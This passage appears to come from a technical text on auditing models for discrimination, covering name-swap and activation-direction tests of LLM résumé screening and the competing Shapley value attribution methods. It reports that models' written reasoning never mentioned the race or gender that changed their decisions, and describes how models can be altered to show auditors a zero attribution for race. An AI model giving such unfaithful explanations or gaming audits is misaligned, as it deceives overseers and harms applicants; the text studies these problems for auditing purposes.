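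The models' explanations did not reveal the effect either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

### What a name swap leaves untested

Swapping the name on an application leaves the applicant's college, jobs, clubs and writing style unchanged, so it cannot detect whether the model infers race or sex from these. Removing names from applications would not prevent the model from doing so.

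Karvonen and Marks tested one such cue separately. They removed the names and added a line saying the applicant was active in a college's alumni technology network. The historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse indicated Black applicants, while Georgetown and Emory indicated white ones. Each group has one college in Washington and one in Atlanta, and the colleges have broadly comparable academic standing. When the prompt included the details about Meta, the open-weight models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges.

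This result is harder to interpret than a name swap because a college also suggests prestige, region and academic focus. To find out whether race was involved, Karvonen and Marks intervened inside the models:

1. They ran a model on separate, artificial texts about people of different races and recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.
2. They took the difference between the average activations for the two groups, which gives a direction associated with race.
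3. While the model read the résumés, they moved the activations along this direction to the midpoint between the groups, in every layer and at every word or part of a word.

They did the same for gender. Although the directions came from artificial texts rather than the résumés, the edit greatly reduced the college gap. Across all tests, the remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

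The edit blocks a causal path from the text through the model's internal representation of race to the decision. The drop in the college gap is good but not conclusive evidence that much of the gap arose through this path, because the same direction may also carry information that merely correlates with race in the artificial texts.

Each test answers a different question:

| What the auditor changes | Effect measured | Left untested |
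|---|---|---|
| The name | The name's effect, with the rest of the text fixed | Inference from colleges, clubs or writing style |
| A statement of race or sex | The statement's effect, with the rest of the text fixed | Whether the model infers the attribute when nobody states it |
| The college | The college's effect, including through prestige and region | Inference from other cues |
| The internal direction | The part of a gap that passes through this direction | Influence that the model represents in another way |

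Changing one cue at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. Suppose a model invites 60% of applicants who have both a Black-sounding name and a Howard affiliation, but 50% of all others. Swapping names on the Georgetown résumés, or colleges on the résumés with white-sounding names, would show no effect. An auditor would need to test all four combinations of name and college to find the 10-point gap. Karvonen and Marks's college test used résumés without names, so it could not detect such an effect.

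None of these tests measures the total effect of race, which includes its influence on applicants' schooling, jobs and choice of words. Estimating that effect would require a causal model of what shapes people's résumés, and an answer to the critics' question about what changing someone's race includes.

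## Shapley values: how to fill in the absent features

A name swap tests one cue at a time. Another common audit divides a single prediction among all the model's inputs, usually with Shapley values. A share of zero does not prove that the model doesn't use the feature.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 as a way to divide a payout among players who earn it together. Let v(S) be the amount that a group of players S could earn without the others. The players join one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the group's earnings. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. With n players, the value of player i is

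φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in S. With two players, this becomes

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination:

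- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole payout.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- **Dummy player:** a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- **Linearity:** a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each.

To explain a prediction about a person, researchers treat the features as players in a game and the prediction as the outcome. They assign the average prediction to the group with no features, so the features' shares add up to the difference between the person's prediction and the average.

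Most models cannot run with an input missing, so calculating v(S) requires filling in the absent features. There are two main ways to do this. In the table, x_S stands for the person's actual values of the present features and X_R for random values of the rest. The last row uses the running example, where A is sex, X is income and U follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1.

| | Interventional (marginal) | Observational (conditional) |
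|---|---|---|
| Formula for v(S) | E[f(x_S, X_R)] | E[f(x_S, X_R) given X_S = x_S] |
| Source of the absent values | all records | records that match the present values |
| Share of men when X = 1.4 is present and A is absent | 50% | about 71% |

If the features are independent, matching on the present values makes no difference, so the two versions agree. Otherwise they generally differ (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Researchers have not settled on either version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the observational version standard, while *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) calls the interventional version the more widely used.

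### Credit for an input that the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a very small model. X₁ and X₂ are 0 or 1 with equal probability, X₂ always equals X₁, and the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The function ignores x₂ completely. For a record in which both inputs are 1, the two versions give these values of v:

| Present features | Interventional v | Observational v |
|---|---|---|
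| None | ½ | ½ |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. When X₂ is present and X₁ is absent, the interventional version draws X₁ from all records, so the average output is ½. The observational version draws X₁ only from records with X₂ = 1, and in those X₁ is always 1. The value of X₂ is therefore

- interventional: ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0
- observational: ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

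The prediction is ½ above the average. The interventional version gives all of this to X₁, and the observational version splits it equally between X₁ and X₂.

Janzing and colleagues consider the second answer a mistake. They criticize the theory behind SHAP, a popular software package based on a 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee. That paper defined its values with the observational formula, but the software used the interventional one as an approximation because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional formula is the right definition, and that attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the observational formula more closely make it worse.

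The argument depends on the difference between features and input entries. Since no entry causes another, setting some entries by hand leaves the others with their usual joint distribution. The average output after setting the entries in S to x_S is then E[f(x_S, X_R)], which is the interventional formula.

Using this formula doesn't require knowing how the features influence one another in the world. The observational formula instead uses the present entries as evidence about the absent ones, so X₂ receives credit for X₁'s effect.

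### The dummy axiom

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, turn the same intuition into a formal requirement. They call feature i a dummy if

f(xᵢ, rest) = f(xᵢ′, rest)

for any two values xᵢ and xᵢ′ and every value of the other features. Their dummy axiom requires every such feature to receive a value of zero. A dummy is exactly a feature with no direct effect at any setting of the other inputs, so the axiom links Shapley values to the strictest claim of no direct effect.

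Interventional values satisfy the axiom, because adding an entry to a group cannot change the average output if the function never responds to that entry. Observational values can violate it, even though they satisfy Shapley's own dummy property. That property, as stated in *The Explanation Game* (2019), gives a player zero if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every group S, and the observational v depends on the data as well as on the model. In the example above, adding X₂ to the empty group raises v from ½ to 1, so X₂ is not a dummy in the game even though the model ignores it.

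Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem on real data. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression in 442 patients. Only three of the ten features received non-zero weights: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven, including age and sex, had no influence on the output, yet all received non-zero observational values. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone who had required a model not to use a feature could wrongly conclude that the model used it.

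They also show how fragile the estimates can be. Suppose a patient shares no feature value with anyone else in the data, which is common with precise measurements. Only the patient's own record then matches on any feature, so whichever feature joins first receives the whole difference from the average prediction. All the features therefore get equal shares, whatever the model does. Analysts can avoid this by also counting records that nearly match, but the shares then depend on how close a match has to be.

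### Combinations that never occur

The objection to interventional values is that they depend on the model's output for impossible records. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, calculating v for X₂ alone requires the output for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a combination that never occurs. Direct effects have the same support problem, but here it affects the explanation of every ordinary prediction.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call this the clearest reason to avoid the interventional version, since models can behave wildly on inputs unlike their training data. They tested it on 10,000 synthetic records with 20 features each. In a normal record, the features were either all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the outliers, which made up 1% of the records, the first five features were close to one of these numbers and the other 15 were close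 to the other. A standard outlier detector classified every record correctly.

A good explanation of why a record is an outlier should give the five largest shares to the first five features. The interventional values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Observational values failed far less often. The interventional values failed because filling in absent features combines parts of two normal records, which often produces an outlier, so the detector flagged records that the calculation had created.

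Frye and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the records, but the average interventional value of sex fell to zero. The observational values were similar for both models. Frye and colleagues conclude that interventional values can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature.

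Whether the zero is misleading depends on the claim it is used to support. If the second network no longer responds to the entry for sex, zero is correct for the direct effect of sex, but not for any influence sex has through other entries.

Interventional Shapley values can be manipulated deliberately. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work on models that relied only on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic records. The researchers changed the models' behaviour on unrealistic records until the sensitive feature's interventional value was zero. A lender could do the same and show an auditor a value of zero for race while deciding every real application by race.

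Aas and colleagues came to prefer observational values on more practical grounds. They examined a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features describing customers' balances and transactions, many of them strongly correlated. For one customer, the observational values attributed the largest increase in predicted default risk to one group of features, while SHAP's interventional approximation attributed the largest decrease to the same group. The true explanation is unknown, but the customer would receive opposite explanations of the same prediction depending on the method.

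### Experiments that assume their answer

Both sides ran simulations to support their case. Janzing and colleagues used linear models, where they took the correct contribution of feature j to be its weight times the distance of its value from the average:

αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ])

In one simulation, the models had three correlated features, one with a weight of zero. In another, they had ten correlated features, three with a weight of zero. Across 1,000 random models, interventional values came closer to the correct contributions than observational values did, and they were especially precise for the features with zero weight.

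Janzing and colleagues also ran a test on real data, using 10,299 records of people's movements that smartphones had collected for research on recognising activities such as walking. Each record has 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and calculated both kinds of Shapley value for a randomly chosen record. The interventional values again came closer to the known contributions.

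Aas and colleagues found the opposite. In their simulations with three features, SHAP's interventional approximation did worse than all their own methods once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. In a harder test with ten features, its average error was 1.18, versus 0.20 for their best method.

The results do not conflict, because each team measured errors against the version it preferred. The first set of experiments measured them against αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), which in a linear model is exactly the interventional Shapley value, so the interventional version could err only through sampling. Aas and colleagues measured how well each method approximated the observational values. The experiments show that the two versions differ substantially on correlated data and that people can estimate both, but they cannot show which is the right definition.

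### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. They recommend interventional values for explaining how a particular model works and observational values for learning about the process that produced the data, and they give one application for each. Lundberg and Lee, whose paper started the dispute, are among the coauthors.

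For the first, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with the average value for all applicants. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is almost guaranteed because the model was linear on the scale they used, which makes the interventional value exactly the change from setting an entry to its average. The test also changes only the entries given to the model, not the applicants' actual features, so neither ranking shows which real step would help an applicant most.

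In the second application, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in samples from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by observational values recovered more of the 40, because genes the model had ignored received some of the credit. The dummy axiom is therefore a disadvantage for biologists who want a list of genes to test in the laboratory.

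A different training method, which spreads the weights across correlated genes, gave a similar improvement with interventional values instead of observational ones. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the observational values took six hours.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues predicted whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs, and trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten inputs. The average gain in accuracy from adding a drug matched its observational value in a single model trained on all ten. This shows more directly that, for an accurate model, the observational value reflects how much a feature helps to predict the outcome, whether or not the function responds to its entry.

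Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help detect bias. Using data from 25,535 people, they trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its observational value was nonzero because it is correlated with the inputs. An auditor could likewise compute the observational value of sex for a lender's model that does not receive it.

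The running example shows how far this works. The table gives the values for the man with an income of 1.4:

| Model | Direct effect of A | Total effect of A | Interventional value of A | Observational value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| X − A | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.14 |

For the model X, the observational value reflects a connection between sex and the score that the interventional value does not. For X − A, however, the observational value would mislead an auditor looking for a total effect. Among everyone with an income of 1.4, the average score is 0.69, while men with that income score 0.4. Learning that this applicant is a man therefore lowers the expected score, even though his score would have been the same had he been a woman.

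Common causes can also give a non-zero observational Shapley value to a feature that does not influence the score. Race can receive such a value in the earlier example of a lender that uses only the region where applicants' grandparents lived.

The values also depend on which features the auditor lists. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index, which the model did not use, the shares of the four features it used became smaller, although the model had not changed.

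### Strongly correlated features

Analysts often use Shapley values to rank features by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of strongly correlated features cannot have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it places one feature above another whenever the model gives it more importance.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model that the training process could produce.
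- **Complete:** it has no ties.

To prove this, suppose income and debt are strongly correlated, and that training a model twice with different random seeds can produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on debt. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, which is unfaithful to the model that relies more on debt. The proof assumes only that such pairs of models exist, and Caraker and colleagues checked it with the proof assistant Lean.

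In one study, feature rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two correlated features were equally important, retraining reversed their order about half the time. The proposed remedy is to average the importance scores over many models, for example 25, and report a tie when the data can't show which of two features is more important.

The problem remains with observational values. Caraker and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for features with equal causal effects and symmetrical positions in the causal graph. If a model gives one of two such features a larger observational value, swapping their roles produces an equally accurate model with the order reversed. With exact duplicates, as in Janzing and colleagues' example, the observational values are always equal, so the ranking is stable but tied.

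Rankings can become stable if one feature has a larger effect than the other, but it is unclear how much larger it must be. With a correlation of 0.9 and a difference in effects of 0.2, the reversal rate is 48% in one of their simulations and zero in another. They also caution that the software in their experiments did not calculate true conditional values, so the evidence about the observational version comes mainly from the theorem.

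Caraker and colleagues conclude that using Shapley values to check whether a model relies on a proxy for a protected attribute amounts to a coin flip when the proxy is strongly correlated with an equally important feature. This is true of conclusions about a type of model or about the next retrained version. It is too strong for an audit of one deployed model, whose exact interventional values are always the same for the same reference data. The dummy axiom also still holds under the theorem, so a feature that no version of the model receives has an interventional value of zero in all of them.

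### What zero and non-zero values prove

Under the dummy axiom, a feature the function ignores receives an interventional value of zero, but a feature the function uses can also receive zero. This happens in a model with the outputs below, where the two inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The inputs are independent, so the interventional and observational values are the same.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Value of x₁ | Value of x₂ |
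|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

For the record (1, 1), the average output is 1 with no features present, ½ with either one present, and 1 with both. The value of x₁ is therefore

½(½ − 1) + ½(1 − ½) = 0

Adding x₁ first lowers the expected output by ½, and adding it second raises the expected output by ½. These contributions cancel, and by symmetry the same is true for x₂. Both features therefore have a Shapley value of zero, even though changing either entry to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

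*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that such cases exist, and that features irrelevant to a prediction can have non-zero values. The second problem occurs with the product f = x₁x₂ and the same independent inputs. The record (0, 0) has an output of 0, and changing either entry alone leaves it at 0. Yet each feature has a value of −⅛, because the average output is ¼ and fixing either entry at 0 lowers it to 0. A non-zero interventional value means that the function responds to the entry for some inputs, but not necessarily for the record being explained.

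An auditor might hope to avoid false zeros by checking every record in the data. This works if the features are independent and all their combinations occur, but it can fail if they are not. Suppose X₂ always equals X₁, as in the earlier example, and the model is

f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 1) = 1, f(0, 1) = 2, f(1, 0) = 1

The interventional value of x₁ is zero for both records that can occur. But flipping the entry for x₁ in either record would raise the output by 1, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2.

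Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a more serious example, with two continuous features whose values lie on a ring. One feature has an interventional value of zero at every point on the ring, although nobody could calculate the model's outputs there without it. They chose the model's outputs outside the ring so that the contributions to this value cancel.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that a feature's interventional Shapley value is zero throughout the extended support if and only if the function does not respond to that feature's entry anywhere in it. The extended support consists of every combination of the values that the features take separately, including combinations that never occur together. An analyst can shuffle each column of the data independently, calculate the feature's Shapley values for the shuffled records, and average their magnitudes. If the average is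 small, removing the feature changes the predictions on the shuffled records only slightly.

An auditor who can run the model on shuffled records could also flip the entry in each record and compare the outputs. This tests the same claim more simply, and the result for each record is easier to interpret.

The table shows what each result allows an auditor to conclude about the function:

| Result | Interventional | Observational |
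|---|---|---|
| Non-zero for one record | The function responds to the entry for some inputs | The function responds to the entry, or the feature is associated with other inputs |
| Zero for one record | Nothing | Nothing |
| Zero for every record that can occur | No response to the entry if the features are independent; otherwise nothing | The same if the features are independent; otherwise nothing about combinations that never occur |
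| Zero throughout the extended support | No response to the entry within the extended support | Not applicable, because no records match an impossible combination |

Neither version supports a conclusion about the total effect, as the models X and X − A show. A Shapley value can include a feature's effects through the other features only if it is computed using a causal model of how the features influence one another.

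## Shapley values that follow causal links between features

Interventional Shapley values are computed by changing only the entries given to the model, so sex gets no credit for its influence on income. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020) therefore say in *Causal Shapley Values* that interventional values can represent only direct effects. They propose intervening on the features in the world instead, so that changing one feature also changes the features it affects.

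The Shapley formula stays the same, and only the definition of v(S), the expected output when the features in S are present, changes:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) given do(X_S = x_S)]

The absent features X_R now take the values their own equations give after the intervention. In the running example, setting sex to "man" raises the average income from ½ to 1, but setting income leaves the share of men at 50%.

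### The two models compared

Sex has no direct effect in the model X and no total effect in the model X − A. The table lists v for each set of present features in both models, for the man with an income of 1.4.

| Present features | X, interventional | X, causal | X − A, interventional | X − A, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| X | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
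| Both | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two versions differ only when A is present and X is absent. The value of A is the average of what it adds when it joins before X and what it adds when it joins after X:

- X, interventional: ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1.4 − 1.4) = 0
- X, causal: ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1.4 − 1.4) = ¼
- X − A, interventional: ½(−0.5 − 0) + ½(0.4 − 0.9) = −½
- X − A, causal: ½(0 − 0) + ½(0.4 − 0.9) = −¼

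If A always joins first, the first bracket gets all the weight, so the causal value of A is ½ for X and 0 for X − A.

| Model | Direct effect | Total effect | Interventional value | Causal value | Causal value, A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| X − A | −1 | 0 | −½ | −¼ | 0 |

Shapley values compare this man with the average applicant, who is halfway between A = 0 and A = 1, so they are half as large as the corresponding effects. When A joins first, income responds to it, and A's value is half its total effect. When income is already fixed, A can add only its direct effect, so its value is half the direct effect, which is also the interventional value. The ordinary causal value is midway between these two. In X − A, the causal value is −¼ even though A has no total effect, so an auditor would be wrong to treat that value as evidence of one.

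The A-first value for a man minus the A-first value for a woman is exactly the average total effect. For the model X, this is ½ − (−½) = 1. This is only an average, however. For the model (1 − 2A)(X − A), the A-first value is zero, although changing sex would change almost everyone's score. An auditor can also calculate the average total effect directly, without Shapley values.

### Direct and indirect parts

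Heskes and colleagues divide what a feature adds when it joins into two parts:

1. **Direct:** put the feature's value into the model while the absent features keep the distribution they had.
2. **Indirect:** let the absent features respond to the intervention on that feature.

When A joins first in the model X − A, the direct part is −½ and the indirect part is +½. When it joins second, the direct part is still −½, but the indirect part is 0 because income is already fixed. Averaging over the two orders gives a direct part of −½ and an indirect part of ¼. For the model X, the direct part is 0 and the indirect part is ¼.

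The split separates the two kinds of influence, but the indirect part is too small because sex gets credit for the path through income in only one of the two orders. Adding features can shrink it further. Suppose sex affects income only through occupation, and model X also receives occupation but gives it no weight. Sex now gets credit only if it joins before both occupation and income, which happens in a third of the orders. Its causal value falls from 1/4 to 1/6, although its total effect is unchanged. In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object that under causal values a feature can lose importance simply because the graph includes variables downstream of it.

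### When a causal value must be zero

A lemma by Raskutti and colleagues gives a condition under which a feature's causal value is guaranteed to be zero. In words, the condition is that intervening on the feature does not change v for any set of the other features. The formula printed with the lemma covers only the case where the feature changes alone:

E[f(X) given do(X_j = x_j)] = E[f(X) given do(X_j = x_j′)]

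That equation is not enough to make the causal value of A zero. The model X − A satisfies it, since its average output is 0 whether an intervention sets A to 0 or to 1, but the causal value of A is −¼. The condition fails once X is held fixed, because fixing A as well lowers the average output by ½. The lemma is correct if the condition holds for every set of fixed features, as its proof requires.

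Read this way, the condition is very strict. For a linear model in the running example, it rules out any total or direct effect, so both weights must be zero.

The converse fails because contributions to different sets can cancel. For the model 2X − A, the contributions of A for a man are

½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1.8 − 2.3) = 0

For a woman, the signs are reversed and the sum is again zero. The causal value of A is therefore zero for every applicant, although A has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of +1. Reporting the direct and indirect parts separately would reveal the problem, since they are −½ and +½ for a man. Raskutti and colleagues know of no general condition that rules out such cancellation, and of no evidence that it is common in practice.

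### Letting causes join first

Placing A first is a special case of the method in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), which predates causal values. The method gives each order in which the features can join its own weight, instead of weighting all orders equally. The resulting values keep all of Shapley's properties except symmetry.

An analyst can use only orders that add known causes before their effects, which gives more credit to root causes, or only orders that add effects first, which gives more credit to immediate causes. The analyst doesn't need the complete causal graph, because features whose causal order is unknown can be added in any order.

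Frye and colleagues applied the first option to a neural network that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Age, sex, native country and race joined before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small observational Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and other features that the network used. Sex accounted for about 3% of the network's accuracy. This is more significant than it seems, because the network was right 85% of the time and always guessing the more common income group would have been right 76% of the time.

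They used the opposite order to test for influence that does not pass through a resolving variable. In two synthetic sets of admissions data, men had a higher admission rate than women:

| Data | Men admitted | Women admitted | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 62% | 38% | Women applied more often to the more competitive department |
| Unfair | 64% | 36% | Department choice, and unrecorded referrals that favoured men |

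Frye and colleagues trained a network on each dataset and added department before gender when computing Shapley values. Gender's Shapley value was close to zero for the fair data and clearly positive for the unfair data, even though the records did not include the referrals.

They call this an unambiguous test, but that claim is too strong. Their v(S) is observational, so the impossibility proof by Kilbertus and colleagues applies to it. In both causal models from that proof, A adds nothing to v(S) once S includes the resolving variable X₁, so A's Shapley value is zero even in the model with unresolved influence.

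Hidden common causes create a similar problem. Heskes and colleagues compared four causal structures that produce the same averages for two related features, X₁ and X₂. The model uses only X₂. The table shows how much of the possible indirect effect each method assigns to X₁. The interventional version always assigns none.

| Relation between the features | Observational | Asymmetric observational | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
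|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | half | all | half | all |
| X₂ causes X₁ | half | none | none | none |
| Hidden common cause | half | half | none | none |
| Each influences the other | half | half | half | half |

If X₁ and X₂ only share a hidden common cause, intervening on X₁ would not change X₂, so X₁ should receive zero attribution. Both causal versions give this result but neither observational version does, so restricting the order of the features cannot replace intervening.

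Asymmetric values can also change when the analyst adds an arrow that carries no influence. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has a value of ¼. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from X₁ to X₂ and lets X₁ join first, the values become 0 and ½. The zero matches the average total effect of X₁, since the average output is ½ for either value of X₁, but changing X₁ would still reverse every individual prediction.

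Heskes and colleagues prefer the symmetric version when the causal order is uncertain, and illustrate it with bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Their model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October 2012 and 6,241 for a day in December, both with temperatures of about 13°C. Interventional values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, while asymmetric values attributed them mainly to the season. Symmetric causal values divided the attribution between temperature and season, reflecting that 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. That may be the most natural explanation for a person who wants to understand a prediction, but it is a drawback when testing a claim of non-use, because it combines two effects that the auditor needs to know separately.

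### Giving credit to arrows

Wang and colleagues avoid the blend by assigning credit to the arrows of the causal graph. Their method compares the person's record with a background record:

1. Start with every variable at its background value.
2. Pass the person's values along one path at a time, from a variable with no causes to the output.
3. Credit the resulting change in output to every arrow on that path.
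4. Average over the orders in which a depth-first search can visit the paths, following each branch to the output before starting the next.

Suppose the background record is a woman with U = 0 and therefore an income of 0. For the man with U = 0.4 and an income of 1.4, the arrows receive the following credit:

| Arrow | Model X | Model X − A |
|---|---|---|
| A → output | 0 | −1 |
| A → X | 1 | 1 |
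| U → X | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| X → output | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The arrow from A to the output carries the direct effect. Adding the value on the arrow from A to X gives the total effect, which is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. For 2X − A, the arrow from A to the output would receive −1 and the arrow from A to X would receive 2, so the cancellation that gave a causal value of zero would be visible.

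Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on linear models of synthetic data and of survival among 9,932 people in a US health and nutrition survey. It recovered both direct and indirect effects without error. Interventional values recovered only the direct effects, while observational and asymmetric values made errors on both. This confirms that the calculation works when the graph is correct, but it provides little evidence about real health data, for which the researchers drew a graph they describe as an oversimplification.

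A nonlinear model of the same survey also produced a misleading observational value. For one person, age had an interventional value of 0.10 and an asymmetric value of 0.16, but an observational value of −0.26, as if being older protected against death. The person's magnesium level was typical of someone older. In orderings where magnesium came before age, it raised the expected age, so adding the person's actual age then lowered the predicted risk.

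*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also assigns credit to arrows but measures it against the average prediction. An edge intervention fixes the value passed along one arrow without changing the other arrows out of the same variable. The method averages each arrow's contribution over all orderings in which each variable's incoming arrows come before its outgoing ones. A feature's credit is the sum of these averages over its outgoing arrows.

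For the man in the running example, the arrow from A to X contributes ½ in both models. The arrow from A to the output contributes 0 in the model X and −½ in X − A. The sums, ½ and 0, match the causal values with A first, but the two methods can give different values when features interact. For the model AX, this method gives A a value of about 0.57, while the A-first value is ½, which is half the average total effect. Sun and colleagues want a cause to receive part of the credit for what it and its consequences produce together, which is impossible if the cause always joins before them. That may be a fair way to divide credit, but the result no longer measures the total effect.

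They also object that Shapley Flow gives no credit to the part of a feature that its causes do not explain. Including background factors in the graph, such as U in the table above, largely answers this objection. Wang and colleagues included such factors in their own experiments.

In tests on synthetic data with a neural network, edge intervention had an average error of 6.84, compared with 19.80 for interventional values, the next best method. On census data, its error was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for causal values, which came second. But Sun and colleagues built the benchmark by splitting features into separate copies for their outgoing arrows, which is close to how they define their own method. The results therefore show that the approximation works, but not whether this is the right way to divide credit.

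### Conditioning on a common effect

The misleading value for age came from treating one feature as evidence about another. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, study a particular form of this problem, which arises when an analyst conditions on a common effect of two variables. In their example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and a patient who has eaten breakfast takes a blood glucose test:

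glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but both raise glucose. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 and a patient's glucose is 133. The probability of diabetes is about 81% if the patient's carbohydrate intake was 50, but only 15% if it was 70, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Observational Shapley values therefore make carbohydrates look protective.

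Martin and Haufe's remedy is to observe the feature under study but set the other features by intervention. They replace the usual difference in v with

E[Y given X_j, do(S)] − E[Y given do(S)]

where Y is the real outcome, and average over sets S with the usual Shapley weights. If someone sets glucose to 133 by intervention, it is no longer evidence about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrates receive a value of zero. Intervening on the feature under study as well would go too far, since neither glucose nor breakfast causes diabetes and both would receive zero.

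One test of the idea used 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features each. It compared the regression weight of X₁ alone with its weight when the analysis also included X₂. Where X₂ was mainly a common effect, observing X₂ usually changed the weight of X₁ greatly, while intervening on X₂ left it almost unchanged. An algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the data, which was possible because the relations were linear and the noise was not normally distributed.

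In a second simulation, a higher body mass index increased the risk of diabetes, from about 12% at an index of 25 to 27% at 35. The new values had the correct sign, but observational Shapley values still made a high index look protective because body mass and diabetes both affected blood glucose and average blood sugar.

Martin and Haufe also analysed measurements of eight proteins, with one of them, PKA, as the outcome. Another, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA on its own. The observational Shapley values for PKC were mixed or negative, while the new method preserved the positive association. This evidence is weaker than the simulations because nobody knows the correct attributions. Matching a single feature's association with the outcome is also a limited test because, as Martin and Haufe argue, such associations can miss interactions.

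Their method measures a feature's relevance to the outcome in the world, so a good model can still use a feature whose value is zero. The best predictor of diabetes in the breakfast example responds strongly to the entry for carbohydrates, as the change from 81% to 15% shows. The insurer's model has the same structure. Car colour is a common effect of race and aggressiveness, so race would receive a value of zero, although the most accurate model subtracts $100 for it. The values also need not add up to the prediction, so they do not divide a model's output among its inputs.

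### The price is a causal graph

Interventional values require only the model and a set of records. Every method in this section also needs causal knowledge:

| Method | Causal knowledge required |
|---|---|
| Asymmetric values | A partial order of causes and consequences |
| Causal values | A partial order, and which groups of features have hidden common causes |
| Shapley Flow | A complete graph and the equations along its arrows |
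| Edge intervention | A complete graph |
| cc-Shapley | A complete graph, from which analysts usually estimate the equations |

The software package *shapr* (2025) requires users to supply causal information before it calculates asymmetric or causal Shapley values. For causal values, the user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order and states whether the features in each group share hidden common causes. If they do, intervening on one feature leaves the others in its group unchanged. Otherwise, the software treats the features in the group as influencing one another.

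A single causal assumption can change the result. Suppose a lender puts sex and income in the same group and declares that only a hidden common cause connects them. With the same model and records, the causal value of sex in the model X then falls from ¼ to zero, even if sex is placed first. Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal information would negate the benefits of their method, and advise users to have an expert verify it. An auditor should not leave these assumptions to the lender being audited.

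An auditor who is unsure of the causal graph can repeat the calculation with several graphs, as with counterfactual fairness. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* describes a study of social disadvantage and the spread of COVID-19 that used three plausible partial graphs.

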